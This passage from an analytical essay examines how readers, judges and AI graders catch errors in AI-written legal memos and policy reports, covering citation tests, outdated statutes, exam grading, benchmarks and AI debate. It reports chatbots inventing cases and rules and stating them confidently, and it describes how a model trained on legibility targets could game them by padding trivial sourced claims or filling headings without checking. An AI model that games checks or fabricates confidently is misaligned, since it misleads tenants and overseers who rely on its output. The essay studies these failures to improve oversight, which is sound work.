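| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 55.5% | 11.6% | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, strict prompt | 68.8% | 16.9% | 1.45 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 51.5% | 5.1% | 1.67 | 0.80 |

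The strict prompt mostly lowered the threshold for flagging a citation, as Verma suggests. But *d′* also rose for 12 of the 14 configurations, so most of them did become somewhat better at telling good citations from bad. (These values are approximate, partly because the false alarm rates cover all sound citations and not only those with a page number.)

GPT-4o caught the most errors with the ordinary prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest. Yet Opus was about twice as good at telling the two kinds of citation apart, and it looked worse only because it flagged so little.

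Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim. The analysts only checked the labels, so it is unknown whether lawyers would do better than the models with the same pages.

### Statutes that have changed

A cited statute can be real, contain the quoted words and support the claim, but no longer be current law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since changed or disappeared. For the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, the figure was 67.1%.

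A link to the current statute doesn't always solve this, because a court usually applies the law in force at the time. In one Thai case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age payment. The court refused in 2014 because siblings were not on the statute's list of heirs. Parliament added them in 2015, so anyone who checks the judgment against today's text will think the court made a mistake. In the deposit dispute, the tenancy ended in 2023, so a tenant who looks up section 8 today needs to know whether it has changed since then and which version governs the claim.

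The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the right section numbers but varied the version of the text. Answers were scored from 0 to 10 by Thai bar exam standards. Reading the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points when an amendment had changed the rule at issue, but did not lower them when only the wording had changed, however extensively. Small edits that changed the rule still lowered scores. A reader therefore can't assume that two similar-looking versions have the same effect.

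The models kept citing nearly the same sections whichever version they read, so a checker who confirmed only the section numbers would have missed the problem. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the researchers examined grades whether a model used the right version.

A chatbot's confidence in an answer also doesn't show whether the law it relies on is out of date. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). On the ten problems about a 2018 reform, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Perplexity invented a seven-day period where the amended Act requires at least 30 days' notice.

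John and colleagues suspect that a mass of older judgments outweighed the reform in the models' training. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because each chatbot did only one problem better on the ten about damages. Meta AI answered 19 of the 60 problems wrongly, yet rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on every one of them. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict.

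### Who looks things up

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires American lawyers to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports their filings. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that spot checks don't meet this duty, because a chatbot may write accurately for several paragraphs before it invents a case. The paper's explanation of why this happens rests on a toy model with hand-picked numbers, but simple arithmetic supports its argument against spot checks. If one of 20 citations is false, a lawyer who checks five at random has only a one in four chance of finding it.

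A rule in the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers to disclose the use of generative AI on the first page of a brief. This disclosure may make a judge more suspicious of every citation, but it doesn't help the judge find a false one. Including a page number with each citation makes it faster to check.

The opposing side often does the checking. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawyer who sued the city of Cleveland and filed an AI-drafted brief. About two weeks later, the city told the federal court that four cases cited in the brief didn't exist and that some quotations weren't in the opinions it cited. The court couldn't find the four cases either and told the lawyer to produce them.

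The lawyer responded with 1,395 pages of case law, which did not include the four cases, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked at a hearing. The court also found that the brief had misrepresented the significance of seven other cases. These were real, so a search for their names would not have revealed the problem. The court imposed a $7,500 penalty, and on 24 November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended the lawyer indefinitely for this and other misconduct.

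The 1,395 pages show how a writer can supply sources and still make checking harder. They may have contained everything needed to test the seven misrepresented cases, but a reader would have had to find it. Four links and four page numbers would have let a reader settle the original question in minutes, and if the lawyer had none to give, that would have been clear at once.

Checking an opponent's citations can be expensive. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, in October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A tenant facing a landlord's AI-written brief may have no one to check its citations.

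Sometimes no one checks a brief's citations before the judge does. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which the court itself discovered invented authorities in a brief. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. One of them said the brief had arrived at the last minute.

Knowing the penalties doesn't seem to be enough to make people check. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Of these, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 52.6% said they checked AI output only "sometimes". Students who had come across several fake citations rated their own checking 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one.

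The researchers suggest that students learn to check after a bad experience. It is equally possible that checking comes first, since students who never look anything up will rarely discover that a citation is fake. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it relied on volunteers describing their own habits. Either way, the students who have never noticed a fake citation are the ones who check least, so their experience is poor evidence that their tools are reliable.

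### Policy reports

A policy report may influence decisions before anyone opens its references, and it has no opposing counsel looking for mistakes. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of its automated welfare penalties, for which it had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000. The Associated Press reported in October that Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher of health and welfare law, had noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book outside the colleague's field. Rudge had never heard of the book, and it didn't exist.

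Rudge then found more invented references and alerted the press. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI and removed a false quotation attributed to a court judgment. The government said the recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but a reader who had judged them by the references would have had to reassess them.

In May 2025 reporters at the news site NOTUS went through the more than 500 references in the Trump administration's *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health and found seven to studies that didn't exist. They confirmed this partly by asking the listed authors. One of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, had not written the paper listed under her name. The White House blamed formatting problems and released a corrected version.

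NOTUS also found that the report had misdescribed some real studies. One, on screens and sleep, had tested college students, not children, as its author pointed out. A reader could have found that the seven studies were missing by trying to follow their links, but catching the error about the students required opening a real study and comparing it with the claim.

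## Claims that only informed judgment can settle

A reader can catch a false quotation by opening the source, but legal memos and policy papers also make claims that no source settles. Suppose the landlord in the deposit dispute had never sent a formal list of deductions, only an email that read, "I'm keeping the deposit because of the carpet and the cleaning." The tenant had one year to sue if the email counts as a "list of deductions" and three years if it doesn't. The tenant could read the whole Tenancy Deposits Act and still not know which deadline applies, because the Act doesn't define the phrase.

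A chatbot could write, "The email is a list of deductions." Any tenant will understand this sentence, but to judge it, a reader needs to know how courts interpret such phrases and why the Act shortens the time limit. Premise 4 requires that reading the text be enough, but whether it is depends on what the reader already knows.

### Costly answers, contested answers and missing answers

Claims like this are hard to settle for different reasons, and only some of them may lack a right answer.

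| Claim | Is there a right answer? | Why it is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No binding case contradicts the memo | Yes | Someone has to search all the relevant case law |
| The landlord's email is a "list of deductions" | Disputed | Lawyers may disagree, and no court has decided the point |
| A lease that tells the tenant to request the deposit "within 30 days of the end of the tenancy" allows an early request | Usually | It may depend on what landlord and tenant meant |
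| A cap on deposits won't raise rents | Yes, but only later | Nobody has tried the cap |
| The cap is worth its costs | Perhaps not | People can agree on every fact and still weigh them differently |

In the lease clause, "within 30 days" could cover the days before and after moving out, or only the days after. A tenant who asked for the deposit a week before moving out met the deadline under the first reading but asked too early under the second. Old emails might show what the two sides meant, or a court might interpret the unclear term against whoever wrote it. "You had 30 days after moving out to ask" is easier to read than the clause, but a tenant who sees only that sentence won't learn that another reading exists.

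Some lawyers doubt that contested questions have right answers. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the Yale law professor Sarath Sanga says that there is a right answer in most fields that test AI, but "in law, there often isn't", and that "two opposing arguments can both be good". Both arguments can be good, but one conclusion may still be right, just as two detectives can each build a good case against a different suspect when only one suspect is guilty.

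The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a better reason for the doubt. He argued that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of unclear ones. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that judges have to choose in unclear cases, and that there is no right answer until they do.

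Ronald Dworkin disagreed, because judges also rely on principles that no statute contains. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, while the dissenters would have followed the statute as written. Dworkin thought such a question usually has a right answer, even if lawyers never agree on it, and that the right answer is the ruling that best fits and justifies the law as a whole.

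Both views have a weakness. If Hart is right, it is odd that judges in hard cases keep arguing about what the law already is. Dworkin needs a way to rank two rulings that fit past decisions equally well but rest on different values, and people disagree about values too.

The tenant doesn't have to settle this debate, because on either view nobody can look up the correct answer on the day the tenant decides whether to sue. A flat statement in the memo that the email is a list of deductions is therefore overconfident. A useful memo would include a warning that the point is open and an estimate of how a court is likely to rule. But Du and colleagues found that models often turn hedged statements into definite ones when they simplify a text, so a model trained for readability might remove that warning.

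### Authority that the memo leaves out

There is a right answer to whether a binding case contradicts the memo, but finding it takes a lot of work. Williams reports that a New York judge considers "jurisdictional slippage" a major problem in AI-generated filings. A filing has this problem when it ignores decisions of the appeal court that binds the judge, even if every case it cites is real, correctly quoted and accurately described.

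Lawyers can estimate omissions in some other tasks. When they use software to pick out relevant emails from a company's files, they can check a random sample of the emails it rejected. If the software rejected 100,000 emails and 5 of 1,000 sampled are relevant, it probably missed about 500. Williams points out that a generated document isn't a selection from a fixed collection. Lawyers can't sample the points a memo should have made, and they can learn little about one memo by checking another.

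Williams's view that reviewers can find omissions only by redoing the work is slightly too strong. A specialist may remember the missing case, and an opponent has a strong reason to look for it. But they would find it through memory or research, not from anything in the memo.

### The Polish judgment exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* describes how three models took the written part of the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about government contracts. The models had to decide a case on given facts. The exam allows a direct comparison between how well their judgments read and how good their law is, because the official committee scored the two separately. It awarded up to 90 points for substance, including 30 for legal provisions, and up to 10 for language. To pass, candidates needed 50 points and no fundamental errors.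 The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the same judgments.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (out of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Substance (out of 90) | 30 | 23 | 5 |
| Legal provisions (out of 30, part of substance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee's total | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-4o's total | 88 | 90 | 85 |

In the case, a public body had rejected a company's bid, and one of the company's documents was incomplete. The official answer was that the body should have asked for the missing material. GPT-4.1 confused the content of the bid with its supporting documents and, according to the committee, "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude reached a largely correct result but supported it with contradictory reasoning and provisions that don't exist. A grader who compared only the result with an answer key might have passed Claude's answer.

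The committee members were experts in this field, yet even they at first had the impression that the judgments were legally valid. They remarked that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Careful reading did expose the errors. This supports premise 4 for readers who know the law and the case as well as the committee did, but a tenant reading a memo doesn't have that knowledge.

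The committee faulted the writing of the judgments as well as the law, giving each only 1 point out of 2 for clarity. GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote simple sentences, but their reasoning was hard to follow because it lacked a logical structure. Readability formulas don't measure logical structure, so a reader who can't see how the reasons lead to the conclusion should take that as a warning, even if the memo scores well.

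The models did much better on questions with definite answers. On 101 test cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy.

GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the official answer but couldn't apply them well. It gave every judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, and it put the best and worst judgments only five points apart, whereas the committee put them 29 points apart. Its language scores for the two stronger models, however, were within a point of the committee's.

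The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the errors, giving the correct size of the judging panel as one member in some places and three in another. Each model wrote only one judgment, and all three models date from 2025, so the marks are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Arguments on both sides of real cases

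*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers more cases and newer models, tested 28 model configurations on 861 exam questions with reference answers and 276 prompts based on 56 real Chinese judgments. The prompts came in pairs, one to defend the court's decision on an issue and the other to attack it. A GPT-5.5 model marked the answers on whether the cited law was relevant, whether they kept to the facts and instructions, and whether the conclusion followed.

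GPT-5.5 High averaged 94.1 out of 100 on whether the conclusion followed. Half the prompts asked it to defend the court and half to attack the court, so it must have averaged at least 88.2 on each side. A reader convinced by one of these arguments has therefore learned little about which side is right, because the model could probably have written a similar one for the other side. These marks may be generous, because the model that gave them belongs to the same family. Two lawyers who marked answers to ten of the prompts gave GPT-5.5 High an overall average of 77.9, compared with its automatic average of 92.8 across all the prompts.

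Weak answers were often fluent and stated plausible rules, but they reached their conclusions by stating a rule too broadly, leaving out a condition or adding a fact. In one medical negligence case, the court had refused to order a second expert appraisal. Qwen3 235B defended the refusal by claiming that the first appraisers had reviewed all the emergency records and electrocardiogram materials, which was not in the prompt. Its answer scored 4 out of 4 for citation and 3 for argument, but only 1 for keeping to the facts and instructions.

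A reader with the case file could catch that error, but a missing condition is harder to catch. If an answer leaves out the requirement to prove that the treatment caused the harm, only someone who already knows the rule will notice, as with the exception in the deposit memo.

On the exam questions, the automatic marks for individual answers correlated with human marks at 0.910. On the real cases, the correlation with the lawyers' marks was only 0.312, so the automatic marks accounted for about 10% of the variation.

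Disagreement between the lawyers probably can't explain most of this gap. Their agreement on the three criteria, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.68, 0.56 and 0.56. If their marks correlate at about 0.6, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. A perfect judge would then correlate with that average at about √0.75, or 0.87, which is far above 0.312.

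When the researchers averaged the marks for each model's answers, the correlation rose to 0.703. Automatic marks may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking of models, but not for deciding whether to rely on a particular memo. The closeness of the automatic and human averages also means little, because Han and colleagues revised the marking rules twice. On the same 200 answers, the automatic average fell from 76.8 to 56.3 and then rose to 71.3, while one lawyer's average was 75.5. The correlations are also imprecise because lawyers marked answers to only ten prompts.

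### Why preference is not evidence of reliability

Law professors seem to rate AI's legal answers highly. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had 16 contract law professors compare short answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask, without knowing who had written them. The professors made 2,918 comparisons and preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' as harmful to students' learning.

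This is good evidence that the AI answers contained few mistakes obvious to an expert, at least in answers of about 90 words on first-year law. It doesn't show how often the answers were right, because the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. They weighed accuracy together with clarity and usefulness, and they had to choose even if both answers were wrong.

A win rate also depends on the competition. A model could win 75% of its comparisons with answers that contain many errors, provided its rivals' answers seem worse. Here the rivals were professors whom the researchers asked to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. In trial runs, each comparison took about 45 seconds, which leaves no time to look anything up.

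The professors also tended to choose longer answers. The researchers' statistical model implies that, with the other measured features equal, the professors would choose an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternative about 65% of the time. They would choose an answer with a Reading Ease score one standard deviation higher only about 43% of the time. These are correlations, and the professors may have chosen longer answers because those answers covered more. Still, readability scores would have been a poor stand-in even for these experts' preferences.

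Salinas and colleagues studied preferences because many legal questions lack a single correct answer. Yet the professors who submitted the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypothetical cases. One of these cases asks how much money a car dealer can recover from a customer who backed out of a purchase. Graders could have marked answers to such questions right or wrong.

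Experts' ratings of correctness can also change when the text stays the same. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the correctness of two documents 4.69 on average when they were labeled as written by a person, but 4.21 when labeled as written by AI. Salinas and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding who wrote each text.

### What expert agreement can supply

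Salinas and colleagues argue that agreement among experts can help where there is no ground truth. If professors agree more often than a general preference for AI answers would explain, they are probably applying a shared professional standard. Professors who saw the same pair of answers agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on both legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Agreement exceeded the researchers' own baseline in every category.

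In hypothetical cases, which are closest to the tenant's problem, the professors agreed 65% of the time, only slightly more than if they had chosen independently. They preferred the answer by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% of the time, and two professors choosing independently at that rate would agree in about 62% of cases (0.74² + 0.26²).

The 16 professors agreed on policy questions clearly more than chance would predict, which is surprising if those questions have no determinate answers. But one of the questions was why contract law disfavors punitive damages, and all the professors had taught from the same casebook, so they may have recognized the standard textbook explanation. A shared preference for longer answers would also have raised agreement.

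Expert agreement is most informative when experts make mistakes independently. Suppose the landlord's email does have a correct classification and three housing lawyers each have an 80% chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all rely on the same handbook, they may share its errors, and asking three lawyers may be no better than asking one. If their errors are independent but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 35.2% of the time.

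For Hart, law rests on what judges and other officials accept, so wide agreement among them can help make an interpretation correct, whereas for Dworkin a whole profession can be mistaken. On either view, disagreement is useful to the tenant because it is a warning that the point is open. Williams therefore wants tests of legal AI to allow for several standards of correctness, from reference answers that a community of practitioners establishes to private ones that a single office sets for itself.

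Automatic judges can mark answers consistently and still be wrong. When the LegalScope judge marked the same 200 answers five times, its agreement with itself was 0.87, 0.80 and 0.76 on the three criteria. This was higher than the agreement between the two lawyers, as expected of a single marker, but the judge's marks still matched the lawyers' poorly.

Experts can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. Three lawyers who read the same memo may all accept it because none of them thinks of a relevant case that it leaves out. They are more likely to find the case if each researches the question before seeing the memo, but then they have done most of the work that the chatbot was supposed to save.

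### Forecasts and values in policy papers

Policy papers also contain forecasts. Suppose a chatbot writes a paper in favor of capping deposits at one month's rent and predicts that "The cap will have little effect on rents." Nobody can score this forecast, because "little" has no agreed size. A better forecast would give a 70% chance that average rents will rise by less than 3% in the two years after the cap starts. Official statistics could then show whether they did. But this forecast takes a longer sentence, so a readability formula would rate the vague one as more readable.

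Even a precise forecast is hard to judge from one outcome. If rents rise by 4%, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 30% chance happen often. Of 100 independent forecasts at 70%, about 70 should come true, so readers can learn more from a forecaster's long record than from one result. Such records are less useful for judging chatbots. Williams notes that AI models change continuously and often don't perform stably even within a named version, so a good record may belong to a system that no longer exists.

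Even if rent increases stay below 3%, the cap may have had nothing to do with it. To judge whether the cap would work before anyone tries it, a reader needs to know how landlords responded to similar rules elsewhere and whether those places resemble the one where the cap is proposed. A clearly written paper can show its assumptions, but the reader still needs this knowledge to tell whether they are plausible.

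The recommendation also depends on values. Suppose the paper estimates that the cap would give 100,000 tenants the use of an extra $600 each, but lead owners to withdraw 500 homes from the rental market. If these are the only effects, recommending the cap implies that giving tenants the use of another $120,000 is worth the loss of one rental home. An economist can check the estimates, but expertise in economics doesn't settle whether that exchange is worth making. A reader who cares most about the supply of homes may reject the cap without finding any error in the paper.

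Experts can still tell a careful weighing from a careless one. Salinas and colleagues expect a strong answer to a policy question to weigh competing considerations, explain the trade-offs and defend a position. An answer that omits the 500 homes fails this test whether or not the cap is a good idea. The chatbot might write, "The cap would help renters." That sentence is easy to read and probably true of most renters, but it doesn't show readers that there was anything to weigh.

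## What a legibility objective should measure without an answer key

Without an answer key, a developer can't reward a chatbot for reaching the right legal conclusion, but can still measure how easily readers find its mistakes. Researchers have hardly begun to do this in law. Williams explains that risk analysts ask how often a failure happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured only how often particular tools fail.

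The table lists five targets that a developer could use, and the errors in the deposit memo that each might bring to light.

| Target | What the developer measures | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How well readers tell altered claims from sound ones in a fixed time | The date, and others if readers can open the sources |
| Traceability | The share of claims that readers can settle from a cited passage within a set time | The false quotation and the account of *Hale v. Orme* |
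| Explicit structure | Whether readers can identify the premises, exceptions, contrary authority and deciding point | Possibly the missing one-year limit |
| Survival of criticism | Whether the conclusion stands after an informed opponent attacks it | All four, if the opponent knows the Act |
| Transfer | Whether training on checkable mathematics or code makes legal memos easier to check | The date, and perhaps others |

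### Planted errors

An experimenter plants errors in some of a memo's claims and gives readers a fixed time, say 15 minutes, to mark the claims they think are wrong. The experimenter then calculates *d′* and *c* from the errors readers catch and the sound claims they wrongly flag. Planting the errors also creates the answer key, because the experimenter knows which claims were changed.

This works only if the original was right, since otherwise a "planted error" might be the correct rule. For a test, specialists can check a few dozen memos beforehand. Training would require thousands of memos, and AI models would probably have to replace most of the readers.

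*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on planted errors in Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers altered some of its 8,700 single-defendant judgments to contain a wrong charge, a missing charge, a prison term or fine outside the legal range, or a sentence that ignored mitigating or aggravating facts.

Qwen3-Max did best of 14 models at deciding whether a judgment contained an error, with a macro-F1 of 88.0. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for flawed and sound judgments, so false alarms lower the score. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1, while LawLLM-7B, a small model trained for legal work, scored 25.0. Errors in fines were the hardest to detect, especially where the law sets the fine as a multiple of the money involved.

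Li and colleagues also compared people with Qwen3-Max on 150 of the judgments. People scored 49.5 and the model 48.5, which could look like guessing. These are also exactly the scores they would get if all 150 judgments contained errors and people caught 147 of them and the model 141. The F1 for sound judgments would then be zero, which would halve the average. Someone who flagged every judgment without reading it would score 50, higher than both. If this explanation is right, the comparison can't show how well people tell flawed judgments from sound ones.

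*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) used errors that are much harder to find. Volunteer lawyers wrote each puzzle by choosing a complex law they knew well, on a subject such as food safety or copyright, and making small changes to clauses that the rest of the law depended on. In one puzzle, they narrowed some definitions so that conduct the law should have prohibited became legal. The new definitions still fitted the ordinary meaning of the words, so even lawyers with some knowledge of the law would probably see nothing odd. Each puzzle took an expert 3 to 10 hours to write.

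Each model received the original law and the altered version and was told to find serious flaws before the new version took effect. The best of the six, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from mid-2025, found the planted flaw 10% of the time. An answer counted only if it matched the lawyer's, so a model got no credit for finding a real flaw elsewhere. The accuracy figure also does not account for false alarms. Sadler and Sherburn report no results for people.

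The two tests used different measures and mostly different models, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from the errors. A model can check a prison term against the legal maximum, whereas a narrowed definition matters only through its effect on other clauses. A detection score therefore depends heavily on who planted the errors. To measure how the writing affects detection, a developer should plant the same errors in two versions of a memo and compare the scores.

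A model trained on this target could learn to repeat itself. If a chatbot states the time limit in four places, readers will easily catch a planted change to one of them, because the other three contradict it. But a chatbot that gets the limit wrong on its own will repeat the same wrong limit all four times. In their citation test, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem for invented cases and mismatched names by making the same change everywhere in a brief.

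### Why omissions are the hardest errors to plant

Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Li and colleagues created wrong charges by borrowing the reasoning and outcome of a similar case. In one judgment this changed "contract fraud" to "fraud", but it also raised the fine from 5,000 to 80,000 yuan and changed most of the articles of law cited. Borrowed reasoning may conflict with the facts in ways that a judge's own mistake would not, so a reader could notice a problem without knowing the difference between the two charges.

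Liu and colleagues found that misrepresented cases were the hardest of their five error types to plant, so they added real mistakes that language models had made. A developer could likewise collect the errors that lawyers have found in a chatbot's earlier memos and insert similar ones into new memos. The collection would still lack the errors nobody noticed, which matter most for legibility.

Omissions are harder still. Li and colleagues created some by deleting charges from judgments. In one case, a drunk taxi driver hit a car, then kicked and punched people when the police took him for a blood test. The altered judgment convicts him of dangerous driving but leaves out obstruction of official duties. A reader can catch the omission because the judgment still describes the violence.

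The deposit memo contains a similar clue because it mentions the landlord's list of deductions. But a chatbot without information about the one-year limit would have no reason to mention the list. To imitate that omission, the experimenter would have to delete the list along with the rule. The text would then contain no sign of the error, and the detection rate would depend on whether readers already knew the Act and thought to ask about a list.

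Omissions are also difficult to score, because readers asked what is missing can name any number of things, and there is no fixed set of sound items from which to calculate a false alarm rate. One solution is to show readers ten possible gaps, three of them real, and ask which would change the conclusion. The experimenter can then calculate both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but the list gives readers help that a tenant at home wouldn't have.

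### Traceability

A traceability score is the share of a memo's claims that a reader can correctly judge from a cited passage within a set time, such as two minutes. If the memo is wrong about *Hale v. Orme* and a reader who opens the case still believes the memo, that claim should count as a failure.

For training, a second model could open each citation and judge whether the passage supports the claim. People would have to check a sample of its judgments, since models often approve passages that don't support the claim.

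There is good evidence that directing readers to the right passages saves time. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students reviewed complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. When AI highlighted parts of the text, students finished about 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. One-sentence AI summaries made no difference, and students given both saved less time than those given highlighting alone.

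Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study that comes closer to checking AI output. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI-written summaries of complaints for correctness and quality of writing. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. Highlighting the words that the complaint shared with the summary didn't help. Two people is a very small sample, and both said the highlighting that saved time also made them trust the summaries more, which would be harmful if the summaries were wrong.

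Access to sources can increase confidence without improving judgment. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage. But checking one cited passage is easier than open-ended research, so links to exact passages might work better.

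A chatbot could raise its traceability score by adding trivial claims. Suppose a memo makes six claims that matter and readers can settle three of them, for a score of 50%. If the chatbot adds 14 trivial claims, such as the year Parliament passed the Act, and links each to a source that settles it, the score rises to 17 out of 20, or 85%. The developer can prevent this by scoring only the claims the conclusion depends on and counting any without a source as failures. But then someone has to decide which claims the conclusion depends on.

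### Explicit structure

That decision is easier if the memo states its premises, exceptions, contrary authority and deciding point separately. A structured version of the deposit memo might read:

> Conclusion: The tenant's claim is in time.
>
> Premises: A tenant "may sue within three years of the day the deposit falls due" (section 8). The deposit fell due on 30 April 2023. Three years from then is 30 June 2026.
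>
> Exceptions: No exception in the Act applies.
>
> Contrary authority: None found. *Hale v. Orme*, at page 14, stops the clock during negotiations.
>
> Deciding point: Whether three years is the right limit.

All four errors remain, but the omission is now a false statement, "No exception in the Act applies", which gives the reader a reason to check the Act for exceptions.

To measure structure, a developer could ask readers what would change the conclusion. For example, would the claim still be in time if *Hale v. Orme* were irrelevant? According to the memo it would, because the three years alone are enough. The memo supplies the expected answers, so the test needs no outside answer key, and a second model could answer the same questions during training. But the test measures only whether readers can follow the argument, not whether it is right.

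The evidence that structure helps is indirect. When Li and colleagues showed Qwen3-Max only the facts and the altered outcome, it detected errors with a macro-F1 of 87.1. Adding the flawed reasoning raised the score to 91.5, so even bad reasons helped the model find errors. Adding the full text of the articles cited in that reasoning lowered the score to 88.3. Stating the reasons therefore seems more useful than supplying more law, at least for this model. Nobody tested whether separate headings would help people in the same way.

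A chatbot can write "No exception in the Act applies" without checking, and a model rewarded for filling in every heading would soon learn to do so. It could also list twenty irrelevant exceptions, so that readers overlook the one that matters. The developer therefore needs someone with a reason to attack the memo's content under each heading.

### Survival of criticism

An informed opponent can supply what a memo leaves out. In court, the landlord's lawyer has a reason to mention the one-year limit. AI debate imitates this by having two AI advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. A developer could measure how often the judge still accepts a memo's conclusion after hearing the opposing argument, and reward the chatbot when the judge does.

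Two recent experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology. The table shows how often people chose the right answer before and after hearing the arguments.

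| Experiment | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Debate had a clear advantage over a single adviser for the mainstream group (71.1% compared with 55.9%), but the advantage was not statistically significant for the skeptics. In 140 sessions, a single adviser argued for a false answer to someone who had started with the right one, and only 49.3% of the final judgments in those sessions were right. A tenant who reads only the deposit memo also relies on a single adviser and could be misled in the same way.

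The improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the percentages, 53 of 92 participants were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance. Participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had led about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic.

When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. A law office might therefore do better to have three reviewers read a memo and its critique and vote separately than to have them discuss it.

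These experiments probably exaggerate the benefit of debate over ordinary use of a chatbot, because a real chatbot is usually right more than half the time. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Reading arguments for both answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Criticism can also make readers doubt a correct memo, so the value of criticism depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

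The critic also has to know more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had stronger models write and criticize solutions to programming and logic problems, with weaker models as judges. Criticism helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In each of those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them.

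This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. The tenant might need only one short note from an independent critic: "The Act has a one-year limit when the landlord has sent a list of deductions. See section 8." The tenant would still have to read section 8, because critics can invent rules too.

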